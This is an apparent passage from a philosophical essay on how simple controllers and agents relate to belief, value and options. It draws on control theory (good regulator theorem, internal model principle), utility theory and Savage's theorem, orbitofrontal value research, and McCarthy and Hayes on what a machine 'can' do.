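A much smaller machine can also do without a separate estimate. Suppose a controller estimates that the air in a room is at 17.6 degrees and the walls are at 16. It could store these two numbers, or it could store their sum and difference, 33.6 and 1.6, and adjust the rest of its calculations accordingly. The heater would receive the same commands. Control theorists call such a recoding a similarity transformation. If the controller's memory ξ follows the first pair of equations below, then for any invertible matrix T a controller with memory Tξ can follow the second:

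ξₜ₊₁ = A′ξₜ + B′yₜ,  uₜ = C′ξₜ + D′yₜ

(Tξ)ₜ₊₁ = TA′T⁻¹(Tξ)ₜ + TB′yₜ,  uₜ = C′T⁻¹(Tξ)ₜ + D′yₜ.

*Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) gives the general formula and notes that the recoding does not change the controller's input-output behaviour or cost.

This matters for controllers that nobody designed in two parts. An engineer can start with an arbitrary controller and repeatedly adjust its numbers to improve its performance, without ever specifying an estimator. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021) show in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* that such a search can stop at a controller that is not optimal. But if the controller where it stops has no redundant memory, it is optimal, and all such controllers are the same up to a similarity transformation. The search can therefore produce an optimal controller in which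 no component holds the estimated temperature, although someone who knew the right transformation could recover the estimate from the controller's memory.

In the simplest case, the recoded memory is a pushmi-pullyu state. For example, suppose a controller runs indefinitely and its best rule is always to make up half of the estimated shortfall. Instead of storing the shortfall of 2.4 degrees, it can store 1.2 and send that number directly to the heater. The number describes the room, since it is half the shortfall, and is also the command. So a system can behave optimally under uncertainty, and update its memory exactly as the evidence requires, without a belief separate from the command to act.

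The separation is useful when the goal changes. If fuel becomes more expensive, the owner of the two-part controller needs to change only the control rule. In the controller that stores 1.2, a new rule changes what the stored number should be, so the owner also has to adjust how the memory responds to readings. This supports Papineau's emphasis on motivation. A separate belief is most useful to a system whose goals change over time, such as an agent that compares several options for several purposes.

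### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Even a controller with no separate estimate might need to model its surroundings to control them well. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator must build a model, and that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

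Their theorem concerns a regulator whose actions R combine with the states S of a system to produce outcomes Z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is low when the same outcome nearly always occurs. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its actions by a mapping from S to R, so that each state of the system has one action that goes with it.

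The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes varies its action in the same state. Suppose that when a room is cold, it tosses a coin to choose between two heaters, one of which brings the room to 20 degrees and the other to 21. If these are the only outcomes, their entropy is 1 bit. Using the first heater 60% of the time would reduce the entropy to 0.97 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. Shifting probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the alternatives lead to the same outcome. It could then always use the same action in that state without changing the outcome, which would make it a mapping from states to actions.

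This is much less than the title suggests. A regulator that tosses a coin between two identical heaters can be optimal without being a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. They acknowledge this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their notion of a model is also weak, because a mapping from states to actions counts as one even if it gives the same action in every state. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has zero entropy. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, reports similar complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof doesn't establish the headline claim.

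The theorem's most serious limitation for a theory of belief is that it doesn't involve estimation. It pairs actions with the states of the system, without requiring the regulator to work out a hidden state from unreliable evidence or to remember anything. A regulator could satisfy it without doing anything like the step from 20 degrees to 17.6.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. In Ruffini's summary, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them.

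The simplest case is a steady heat loss. Suppose a room loses 1,000 watts at its set point, and a heater supplies 500 watts for every degree the room is below it. If the loss is treated as constant, the room settles 2 degrees too cold, because the heater supplies 1,000 watts only at that shortfall. To remove the shortfall, an engineer can add a component that keeps a running total of past shortfalls and heats in proportion to it. The total grows until the room reaches the set point and then stays constant, so the heater keeps supplying the 1,000 watts that cancel the constant loss. To cancel a loss that rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period.

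In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind an abstract version of the principle. The environment produces disturbances and is not affected by the controller. The controller can observe the thing it controls. Wherever the whole system starts, it must eventually reach the target and stay there. Once the whole system is on target, the controller must run without using its inputs, and each state of the environment must correspond to exactly one state of the whole system.

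The last two assumptions are strong. Baltieri and colleagues find the final one hard to justify, and show that without it the controller still has a model, but of the whole system, including the controller itself. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the assumption about inputs. Its target is a range, and draughts keep changing the room's temperature within that range, so the thermostat has to keep responding to its sensor even while it is succeeding. The principle therefore doesn't establish that a thermostat contains a model.

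Baltieri and colleagues also prove that a controller that meets the assumptions can be interpreted as having beliefs about the system it models. But these beliefs change on a fixed schedule regardless of the readings, like those of a passenger who works out where a train must be from the timetable and never looks out of the window. This is the Kalman filter's prediction step without the step that updates beliefs from evidence.

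Ruffini defines a model in terms of shared information rather than as a copy. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest possible description of the world. Suppose switching on the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world's output by 20 bits. Ruffini proves an upper bound on the probability of any explanation of that output, and the bound halves for every bit by which the information shared between world and regulator falls below 20. The result also applies to nonlinear systems, but it shows that a model is probable rather than necessary, and it relies on a prior that favours short programs.

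### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. Each internal state of their agent determines an action, and each sensor reading moves the agent to a new internal state. An observer chooses a good set G, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a nonempty regulating set R that is closed, meaning that a system that starts in R never leaves it.

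A simplified thermostat meets this definition. Suppose the room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The switch has the same limits as before, 19 and 21. If G is every combination with the room between 19 and 21, the following four combinations form a regulating set:

| Switch and room now | Next reading | Switch and room next |
|---|---|---|
| On, 19 | 20 | On, 20 |
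| On, 20 | 21 | Off, 21 |
| Off, 21 | 20 | Off, 20 |
| Off, 20 | 19 | On, 19 |

Virgo and colleagues then define the agent's belief in state *x* as the set of environment states that go with *x* in the regulating set:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ R}.

The thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs only divide the states into possible and impossible, without assigning them probabilities.

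The beliefs must also change as a reasoner's would. If the switch is on and the room is at 19 or 20, one step of heating will bring it to 20 or 21. A reading of 21 then rules out 20, so a perfect reasoner would be certain of 21. The thermostat's switch turns off, and its new belief is "20 or 21". This belief includes the true temperature but has lost some information, which is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget. They require only that the new belief never exclude a state that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading.

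Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs restate the regulating set and the goals restate the good set. The model of how heating affects the room comes from the observer's description of the environment, and the theorem doesn't require the thermostat to store it.

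The observer also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success, and which regulating set to use. If success meant keeping the room between 18 and 22, the largest regulating set for the same thermostat would give the vaguer beliefs "between 18 and 21" when the switch is on and "between 19 and 22" when it is off. Nothing inside the thermostat would have changed, but the observer still can't attribute just any beliefs to it, because how the thermostat and the room behave determines which interpretations are consistent.

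These beliefs can be false because the actual environment may differ from the one in the model. If there were a candle under the sensor, an observer whose model left out the candle would say the thermostat believed the room was at 19 or 20 degrees when it was really at 14 or 15.

The theorem covers objects that hardly seem to believe anything. A doorstop holding a door open is a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its belief is always the same, however complicated the environment. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model, though they don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is. The thermostat's model is slightly less trivial, because it has two beliefs and changes between them in response to evidence. The model in Watt's governor, whose arms can take many positions, would probably be less trivial still, although the proof covers only deterministic systems that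 change in separate steps. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs about a case that change with each clue and determine where the detective looks next.

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour may be unsure even how to separate its beliefs from its goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper shows that every system has at least one such interpretation, though possibly a trivial one, and usually many. In this framework, an agent's goal is for some event to happen at least once, and the agent may be unable to tell whether it has happened.

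A robot throws balls in the dark, trying to get at least one into a bucket that is either on its left or on its right. After several throws to the left, it should try the right. If a ball has already gone in, further throws make no difference, so the robot should plan for the case in which every throw so far has missed. It behaves as if it had learned that the bucket is probably on the right, although it has no evidence of this. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", because the apparent belief depends partly on the goal. They also prove that another interpretation, in which the beliefs follow the evidence in the ordinary way, always fits the same behaviour equally well.

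## Evaluation: ranking states by a standard of value

To act on a belief about the room's temperature, an agent also needs a standard by which some temperatures are better than others. These standards range from a single target to a full scale of utilities, and an agent with a cruder standard can't make some kinds of decision.

### From a set point to a utility scale

The simplest standard is a set point. A temperature controller subtracts its reading from its set point to get an error signal, such as "2.4 degrees too cold", which it uses to set the direction and size of its correction. But this signal evaluates only the room's present state. To choose between running the heater and closing a window, the controller would need the error that each action would leave. Even those errors would measure only distance from the set point in degrees, and the people in the room may mind 2 degrees too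 cold much more than 2 degrees too warm.

An agent can classify states as good or bad even if they aren't actual. It can then go through its options until it finds one that leads to a good state, and take it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, notes that an agent can select goals simply because they have positive value. But this classification gives the agent no reason to prefer one option to another if both lead to good states or both lead to bad ones.

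An ordering compares good states with one another and bad states with one another. It is complete if, for any two states, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. An agent with a complete and transitive ordering can always find a best option, or several tied for best, if it has a finite number of options and knows their outcomes.

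Reasonable methods of comparison can fail to produce such an ordering. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, suggest that someone looking for a flat might compare the candidates on each feature separately and choose the one that wins on most of them. Suppose the candidates are these:

| | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Middle | Worst |
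| Flat B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Flat C | Middle | Worst | Best |

Suppose a person choosing among three flats prefers, of any two, the one that is better on more criteria. Flat B beats A on size and location, C beats B on price and location, and A beats C on price and size, so whichever flat the person picks, they prefer another one.

Even a perfect ordering of states isn't enough to choose between options when the agent is unsure what an option will lead to. The two commuters below both prefer arriving early to arriving a little late, and a little late to very late. They also agree that the probability of heavy traffic is 0.3.

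| | Very late | A little late | Early | Expected utility of bus | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commuter | 0 | 6 | 10 | 7 | Bus |
| Second commuter | 0 | 8 | 10 | 7 | Walk |

The two commuters have the same rankings and probabilities, so a rule that used only these would have to give both the same advice, which would be wrong for one of them. They differ in how much of the distance from "very late" to "early" lies below "a little late". This share is six tenths for the first commuter and eight tenths for the second, so the second should take the bus only if the probability of light traffic is above 0.8.

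The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling the first commuter's utilities and adding 5 gives 5, 17 and 25. The bus then scores 19 and walking scores 17, so the bus is still the better option. Any change of the form U′ = *a*U + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, preserves every choice because it preserves the ratios between differences.

Pollock gives another reason to have a scale as well as an ordering. If 300 yes-or-no features are enough to describe the world, it has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. No agent could store a ranking of them all. But if the values of separate features usually add up, the agent can store a few hundred numbers and calculate the value of a state when needed. It can record exceptions individually, such as ice cream being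 worth less just after a dill pickle. Ranks can't be added this way. If an agent knows only that tea is third on a list and a biscuit fifth, it can't work out where to put tea with a biscuit.

### Drives and preferences

Sterelny traces belief back to simple detection systems but doubts that desires developed in the same way. As Spurrett explains, Sterelny distinguishes drives from preferences. A drive, such as thirst, signals that the body has departed from a condition it needs, and the feeling it produces may directly push the animal to act. A preference represents some state of the outside world as a goal and allows the animal to work out how to reach it. By this distinction, the thermostat's error signal is at most a drive.

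Sterelny asks what an animal that already gets thirsty would gain from having preferences about drinks. Beliefs are worth the resources they require partly because predators and parasites send misleading signals. An animal's organs do not benefit from misleading one another, so natural selection should make the body's signals of its needs clear and reliable. If two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can determine which one the animal acts on, without the animal representing how much either need is worth.

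Sterelny sees some advantages in preferences. They free an animal from immediate feelings, can change with experience, and let it balance several aims instead of obeying the strongest drive. But Sterelny thinks that few if any species besides hominids have them, and that even people act on them only part of the time. The clearest cases of people acting on preferences are games like bridge and chess. Spurrett objects that Sterelny gives little reason why a system of drives couldn't also balance several aims.

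The body's signals may be less reliable than Sterelny supposes. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) gives the example of artificial sweeteners, which set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature is another example, because its receptors are unevenly distributed. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks about four, and the lips almost no cold receptors. To tell whether the whole body is too cold, the nervous system has to combine many of these signals, much as a reed warbler combines several cues about an egg. The body also contains other organisms, whose interests may conflict with its own.

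### Many needs and one body

Spurrett's own explanation of preferences starts from the problem of choosing actions. Spurrett uses the word more broadly than Sterelny does, to mean any internal state that represents the value of an action or situation, given the animal's needs and surroundings. A preference in this sense needn't be conscious or represent a goal, so rats and insects can have preferences too.

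In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with separate appendages for drinking, feeding, scratching its head, and so on. Each appendage could respond to its own need without regard to the others, as a car's airbag responds to a sudden deceleration. Real animals have one mouth and a few limbs, so doing one thing usually means not doing another. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington described how nerve signals competing for the same muscles converge on a "final common path", which only one of them can control at a time.

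The competing actions also differ in their drawbacks and benefits. Going to a waterhole might take energy and time and risk an encounter with a lion, while staying put might mean missing a chance to mate. Spurrett argues that an animal can use its body more efficiently if it represents the value of each available action and lets these values influence which action it performs.

A fixed order of priority takes less computation, and some animals use one. Sea slugs eat almost anything, but when they lay eggs they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't eat the eggs. The slug doesn't need to represent the eggs as bad food. But a fixed order allows no trade-offs. An animal that always put water before food would leave a large meal for a sip of water it hardly needed. Animals are often more flexible. For example, very hungry ones will forage in places that better-fed ones avoid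 as too dangerous.

To make trade-offs between water, food and safety, an animal has to compare them. Spurrett thinks that no physical quantity such as calories could serve as the common measure, because the scarce resource is sometimes energy, sometimes water and sometimes time. The measure therefore has to be more abstract, like utility. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who gave rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, concluded that orderly choice is impossible without a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that such a scale is one good solution, and that selection will favour it where the machinery for it can evolve and the benefits outweigh the resources that machinery uses. An animal might therefore compare foods in detail but use a simple threshold to switch between feeding and fleeing.

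Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. Some reinforcement-learning programs compare the reward that follows an action with the reward they expected, and adjust their future behaviour by the difference. They can learn to act well without any model of how the world works. They must still tell situations apart, so they need Bradley's first capacity. Spurrett adds that such programs are often given the information they need to do this. A chess program, for instance, usually receives the exact position of every piece, so it doesn't have to identify the pieces itself.

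### The search for a scale of value in the brain

In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that they had found neurons encoding value in macaque monkeys. They repeatedly offered a monkey two juices in varying amounts and recorded what it chose. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that usually prefers grape juice to apple. Offered one unit of grape or three units of apple, the monkey takes the grape half the time. The experimenters infer that grape juice is worth three times as much to the monkey as apple. Two units of grape should then be worth six of apple, and a neuron that encodes value should respond equally to both.

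The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some tracked the value of a juice on offer, and others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Their activity did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right.

A neuron that appears to track value might instead be responding to some feature of the reward, such as its size. McDannald, Esber and colleagues suggested this about several studies, but their *Correction* (2014) acknowledges that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had argued against it. The best evidence came from comparing sessions with different pairs of juices. When one juice was worth much more than the other, neurons also tended to be much more sensitive to its amount.

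Later experiments that electrically stimulated this part of the brain showed that the offer values encoded there influence what monkeys choose, according to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) gave mice a similar choice between juices and used light to switch off a corresponding region. The mice's choices became more variable, and the relative value of the juices inferred from those choices changed erratically.

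Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally uses a scale of value. By "value" they mean a single number for how much an item is worth, in units that apply equally to food, water and free time. Experimenters infer this number from choices, so anything that affects choices, including attention and the vigour of a movement, will correlate with it. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Other studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence shows this dependence on the alternatives. A scale of value should provide the input to a comparison between options, but these responses could be the result of one.

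Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether the values can be added together. In one experiment, researchers could tell from a monkey's neurons which of four amounts of juice was on offer, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres. But the neurons might have been distinguishing four familiar rewards without placing them on a scale. If the brain uses a scale with real units, two offers of 0.05 millilitres, combined for the first time, should produce neural activity like that for a single offer of 0.10. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this. The inference from the grape juice has a similar gap, because it assumes that three units of apple juice are worth three times as much as one.

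They propose instead that the brain often learns what to do without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program that directly learns which action to take might end up with the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes a best action, but its weights only separate that action from the others. They don't show that 2 drops are better than 1, or that the fourth action is as good as the third. This also complicates Spurrett's argument from reinforcement learning, since a program can learn to act well and end up with hardly any ranking of its actions.

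One experiment that Hayden and Niv cite suggests that people learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better one from the punishing pair. They tended to choose the one from the punishing pair, apparently because it had been the right choice in that pair. If they had learned the options' values on a common scale, they should have preferred the other option.

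Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced. An alternative to the view that the region signals value is that it represents the structure of a task, from which the brain can predict outcomes and their value. Switching the region off in mice doesn't decide between the two views, because losing this representation could also make choices erratic. The juice experiments are good evidence that something close to value influences choices between juices, but they don't show that the same scale covers water, safety and free time. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and dispute only that it usually decides this way.

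### What choices reveal

Many economists wouldn't be troubled if the brain contained no utilities. As Hayden and Niv recount, Milton Friedman compared economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if using geometry but doesn't need to know any. Savage proved a theorem that gives "as if" an exact meaning.

Savage's theorem starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. The preferences must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome must not affect the choice between them, a condition called the sure-thing principle. The ranking of outcomes must be the same in every state, and which of two events the agent would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Given these and some further technical conditions, including one that requires a very rich set of states, Savage proved that there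 are a probability function P and a utility function U such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility, calculated from P and U, is higher. P is unique, and U is unique except for its zero and unit.

A person's choices between bets can determine both their probabilities and their utilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £10 if traffic is heavy and winning £10 if they draw a red ball from a bag in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. The prizes are the same, so they must give heavy traffic a probability of 0.3. Once the probabilities are known, choices between certain outcomes and gambles reveal the utilities. If someone is indifferent between being a little late for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of being early and a 0.4 chance of being very late, they must place "a little late" six tenths of the way from "very late" to "early" on the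 utility scale.

Pollock stresses that the theorem establishes only that a scale exists. It doesn't show that anyone stores these numbers, and he adds that people rarely assign numbers to their values or calculate with them. The theorem also requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform, such as taking a bus that arrives early only when traffic is heavy.

A heater controller has far fewer choices than the theorem needs. Suppose it turns the heater on whenever it gives the room more than a 0.25 probability of being cold. Let *b* be the benefit of having a warm room rather than a cold one, and *c* the cost of the fuel. If *p* is the probability that the room is cold, heating it is worth *b* − *c*, and leaving the heater off is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. Heating is better when

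*b* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which means *p* > *c*/*b*.

The threshold therefore shows that the fuel costs a quarter of what the warmth is worth. The numbers could be 1 and 4 or 10 and 40. Even Savage's theorem doesn't fix the unit of utility, so this isn't a flaw in the controller. But the controller's choices reveal only this ratio, and not, for example, whether a room at 5 degrees is worse than one at 15.

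An observer needs to know the probability to work out even the ratio, but normally sees only that the heater comes on at a certain reading, say 17 degrees. In the earlier example, a reading of 17 gave a 0.94 probability that the room was below 19 if the sensor was good, and 0.41 if it was poor. The fuel must therefore cost 0.94 times what the warmth is worth if the controller treats its sensor as good, and 0.41 times if it treats the sensor as poor. The heater comes on at 17 degrees in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't show which ratio is right.

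The observer could settle this for a person by offering a separate bet on whether the room is cold, but the controller can't take bets. Even if it could, no number of bets would be enough without the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state. An agent that thinks cold and warm equally likely will choose exactly as one that gives cold a probability of 0.2 but counts everything that happens in a cold room 2.5 times as much and everything in a warm room 0.625 times as much. An engineer could perhaps find out which of these agents the controller is by opening it and looking for stored probabilities and utilities. Neuroscientists who look for value in the brain are trying to do something similar.

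### Whose standard it is

Decision theorists usually take an agent's values as given. Bradley writes that rationality requires these values to be consistent but doesn't dictate what they should be. Bradley also writes that an agent's standards often come from its projects and responsibilities. The thermostat's standard comes from the person who sets the temperature.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued in the 2009 paper *Defining Agency* that a genuine agent must have norms of its own. They define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. A living cell, for example, continually rebuilds its own parts and would stop being a cell without food, so food is good for the cell whether or not anyone else cares. A temperature of 20 degrees is not good for a thermostat in this sense, because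 the thermostat would last just as well in a room at 15.

One difficulty is that living things don't always act to keep themselves going. Pacific salmon die after spawning, and some people go on hunger strike. A defender could reply that a person sustains a way of life or a set of commitments as well as a body, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living organisms. But the more things an agent may be sustaining, the easier it is to find one that fits whatever it does. The standard might instead be reproduction, which would fit the salmon. Spurrett leaves open whether an animal's ultimate goal is survival, reproduction or a mixture of the two, since it needs food, water and safety in any case.

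Survival is also a crude standard. By itself it only divides states into those in which the organism survives and those in which it dies. If the organism can register how close it is to dying, it can rank some of the states in which it survives. But this gives it no obvious way to choose between two safe meals, and people have detailed preferences about many things that don't affect their survival.

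A more basic objection is that a standard can come from outside and still be the agent's own. A civil servant who awards grants by criteria that a minister wrote still decides who gets the money, and people get many of their values from their parents. Unlike a thermostat, though, the civil servant has other values to judge the criteria by, and could refuse to apply them.

Self-maintenance also doesn't distinguish controllers by how they evaluate states. Suppose a program controls the fan that cools a computer's processor. A program running on that processor helps to sustain itself, because overheating would stop it, while one running on another machine doesn't. The first program comes closer to meeting the definition, though it still doesn't build or repair its own parts. But both programs could have the same set point and error signal, and could use them to make the same decisions.

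## Options: identifying what one can do

A decision table starts with a list of options, which someone or something has to produce. McCarthy describes a heating system that could not produce one. In McCarthy's house, thermostats upstairs and downstairs signaled a central system to start or stop the flow of hot water to each floor, and another thermostat signaled the furnace to heat the water. One day it was too hot upstairs. The system was trying to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy had wondered whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that its floor was too cold, or the furnace's thermostat that the water was too cold, but neither had made a mistake.

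The system could not turn off the upstairs heat, and McCarthy sees no reason to say it knew that it couldn't. It had no way to report the failure or allow for it. The household solved the problem by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. McCarthy points out that the system was physically capable of doing this too. But its built-in list of actions didn't include this option, though it still included turning off the upstairs heat, which no longer worked.

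### What a machine can do

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to define "can" so that a program could consider alternatives and still count as a deterministic machine. A deterministic machine such as a thermostat will do exactly one thing in a given condition, so it may seem odd to say that it can do anything else. They treat the world as a system of interacting automata, machines whose next state depends on their present state and the signals they receive.

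To find out what one automaton *p* can do, imagine cutting its output lines and feeding in signals from outside. Then

can(*p*, π, *s*)

is true if some sequence of signals on those lines, starting from situation *s*, would eventually bring about the condition π. The signals that *p* would actually have sent don't matter.

McCarthy and Hayes give an example with three automata, here called A, B and C. B keeps a running total that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from A and twice the number it receives from C. A sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. C can send 0 or 1, but always sends 0. The total goes 2, 3, 4 and so on, so it is never 1. But A can make it 1, because the total would be 1 if A's line carried a 1 at the first step. C can't, because A's 2 arrives at the first step whatever C sends, and the total never falls.

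The same test gives the right answers about McCarthy's house. No sequence of signals to the stuck valve would have closed it, so the part of the system controlling it could not cool the upstairs. The whole system could, because some combination of signals to the furnace and the other valves would have let the house cool.

McCarthy and Hayes think a program that decides by reasoning should consider itself able to achieve, roughly, anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. This is appropriate because the program doesn't know what it will do until it has finished reasoning.

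The answer also depends on where we imagine the cut. Suppose someone on a beach sees a child struggling a long way out. If we cut at the person's joints, they can reach the child at top speed, because some sequence of joint movements would do it, however much strength it took. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, their muscles limit what they can do. But they could reach the child even if they had never learned to swim, because the right nerve signals would produce the right strokes. McCarthy and Hayes say the same about riding a unicycle.

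McCarthy and Hayes also imagine cutting at an "organ of will", which sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the person's knowledge is. A non-swimmer can't reach the child in this sense. Similarly, a person can't dial the President's secret telephone number without knowing it, although their finger could press the right buttons. They don't think any of these senses is best, since people use them all.

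If the current varies, we could define "can" in two ways. Under the first definition, the swimmer can reach the child only if one fixed sequence of strokes would work whatever the current did. Under the second, the swimmer may adjust each stroke to the current. McCarthy and Hayes don't know which definition is preferable, but the second seems closer to ordinary usage, because under the first hardly anyone can swim anywhere in the sea.

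### Acts or decisions

In all these senses, what the swimmer can do depends on facts about the swimmer and the sea. The swimmer may have to choose without knowing these facts, so philosophers disagree about what should go in the rows of a decision table.

Expected utility theory doesn't determine which propositions are an agent's options, because it can give a score to any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It would score very highly, but nobody can now bring it about. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, notes that both Savage and Jeffrey say little about which propositions or acts are options.

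Agents are sometimes unsure what they can do, which complicates the obvious definition of options as the acts an agent can perform. Suppose the swimmer thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they are strong enough to reach the child. Saving the child this way is worth 10, getting into difficulties halfway is worth −10, and fetching a lifeguard, who would probably arrive in time, is worth 6.

| | Strong enough (probability 0.6) | Not strong enough (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
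|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the child | 10 | Impossible | 10 |
| Set out to swim | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Fetch the lifeguard | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If "reach the child" counts as an option, it has the highest score, 10. But this score ignores the risk of failure because it assumes that the swimmer reaches the child. Setting out to swim scores only 2, which is less than fetching the lifeguard, so the swimmer should fetch the lifeguard. Swimming would be better only if the probability that the swimmer is strong enough were above 0.8.

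In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) gives a more general version of this problem. Nobody can be completely certain that they aren't paralysed. If "raise my arms" were an option, it might score well simply because people who raise their arms aren't paralysed, but wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms.

Hedden concludes that an agent must both be able to take an option and believe they can. Hedden also requires that two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. Otherwise, what an agent ought to do could depend on facts the agent has no way of knowing, and the theory would give poor guidance.

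To see how these requirements rule out acts, suppose two swimmers on different beaches have the same beliefs and desires, but only one is strong enough to reach the child. If their options are whatever they can actually do, the strong swimmer should reach the child and the weak one should fetch a lifeguard, although neither can tell which one they are. If their options are whatever they believe they can do, and both are confident they can reach the child, the weak swimmer ought to do something impossible. If their options are whatever they know they can do, the strong swimmer has an option the weak one lacks, even though they are equally confident.

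Hedden's solution is that options are decisions. Both swimmers can decide to swim, and both can decide to fetch a lifeguard. Whether the decision to swim would succeed is part of its outcome. On one account, which Hedden takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person can make any decision they don't believe would be ineffective. If this is right, people with the same beliefs can make the same decisions.

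Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports Bratman's account. Someone offers you a large sum of money to decide now that you will later drink a toxin that would make you briefly ill. You get the money for deciding, whether or not you drink the toxin. You therefore expect to change your mind before drinking it, and this seems to prevent you from making the decision at all.

### Agents who cannot even try

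A decision is different from an attempt. Mullen gives the example of a man who doesn't know that someone has strapped down his arm. His decision to raise it sets off an attempt, in which his nerves fire and his muscles tense, but the arm doesn't move. Attempts might also seem safe to list as options, since an agent can apparently always try.

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock rejects the assumption that agents can do whatever they choose, which he calls "action omnipotence". An agent may be unable even to try. For example, a swimmer with a severe fear of water might choose to swim and then freeze on the shore. Pollock looks for a kind of action that an agent can perform infallibly, considering basic actions, deciding, willing and trying, but gives up on finding one.

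Instead, Pollock would change the way we score actions, to allow for the possibility that the agent can't perform the action or can't even try. Suppose the swimmer has a 0.1 probability of freezing, which is worth −5 because it wastes time. If setting out to swim is worth 2, choosing to swim is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1.3. An action can then be on the list even if the agent might fail to perform it, as long as its score accounts for that possibility.

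Decisions can fail too. Schwarz uses a type of example made famous by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon watches a person's brain and will strike them down if they are about to make a certain decision. Suppose such a demon is on one of the two beaches and will strike if the swimmer there is about to decide to swim. The two swimmers still have the same beliefs and desires, but only the one on the other beach can decide to swim.

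This puts two of Hedden's requirements in conflict. If the swimmers must have the same options, and each must be able to take them, then deciding to swim isn't an option for either of them. The same reasoning applies to any decision anyone could make, because we can imagine someone who has the same beliefs and desires but whom a demon would prevent from making it. It seems to follow that nobody ever has any options.

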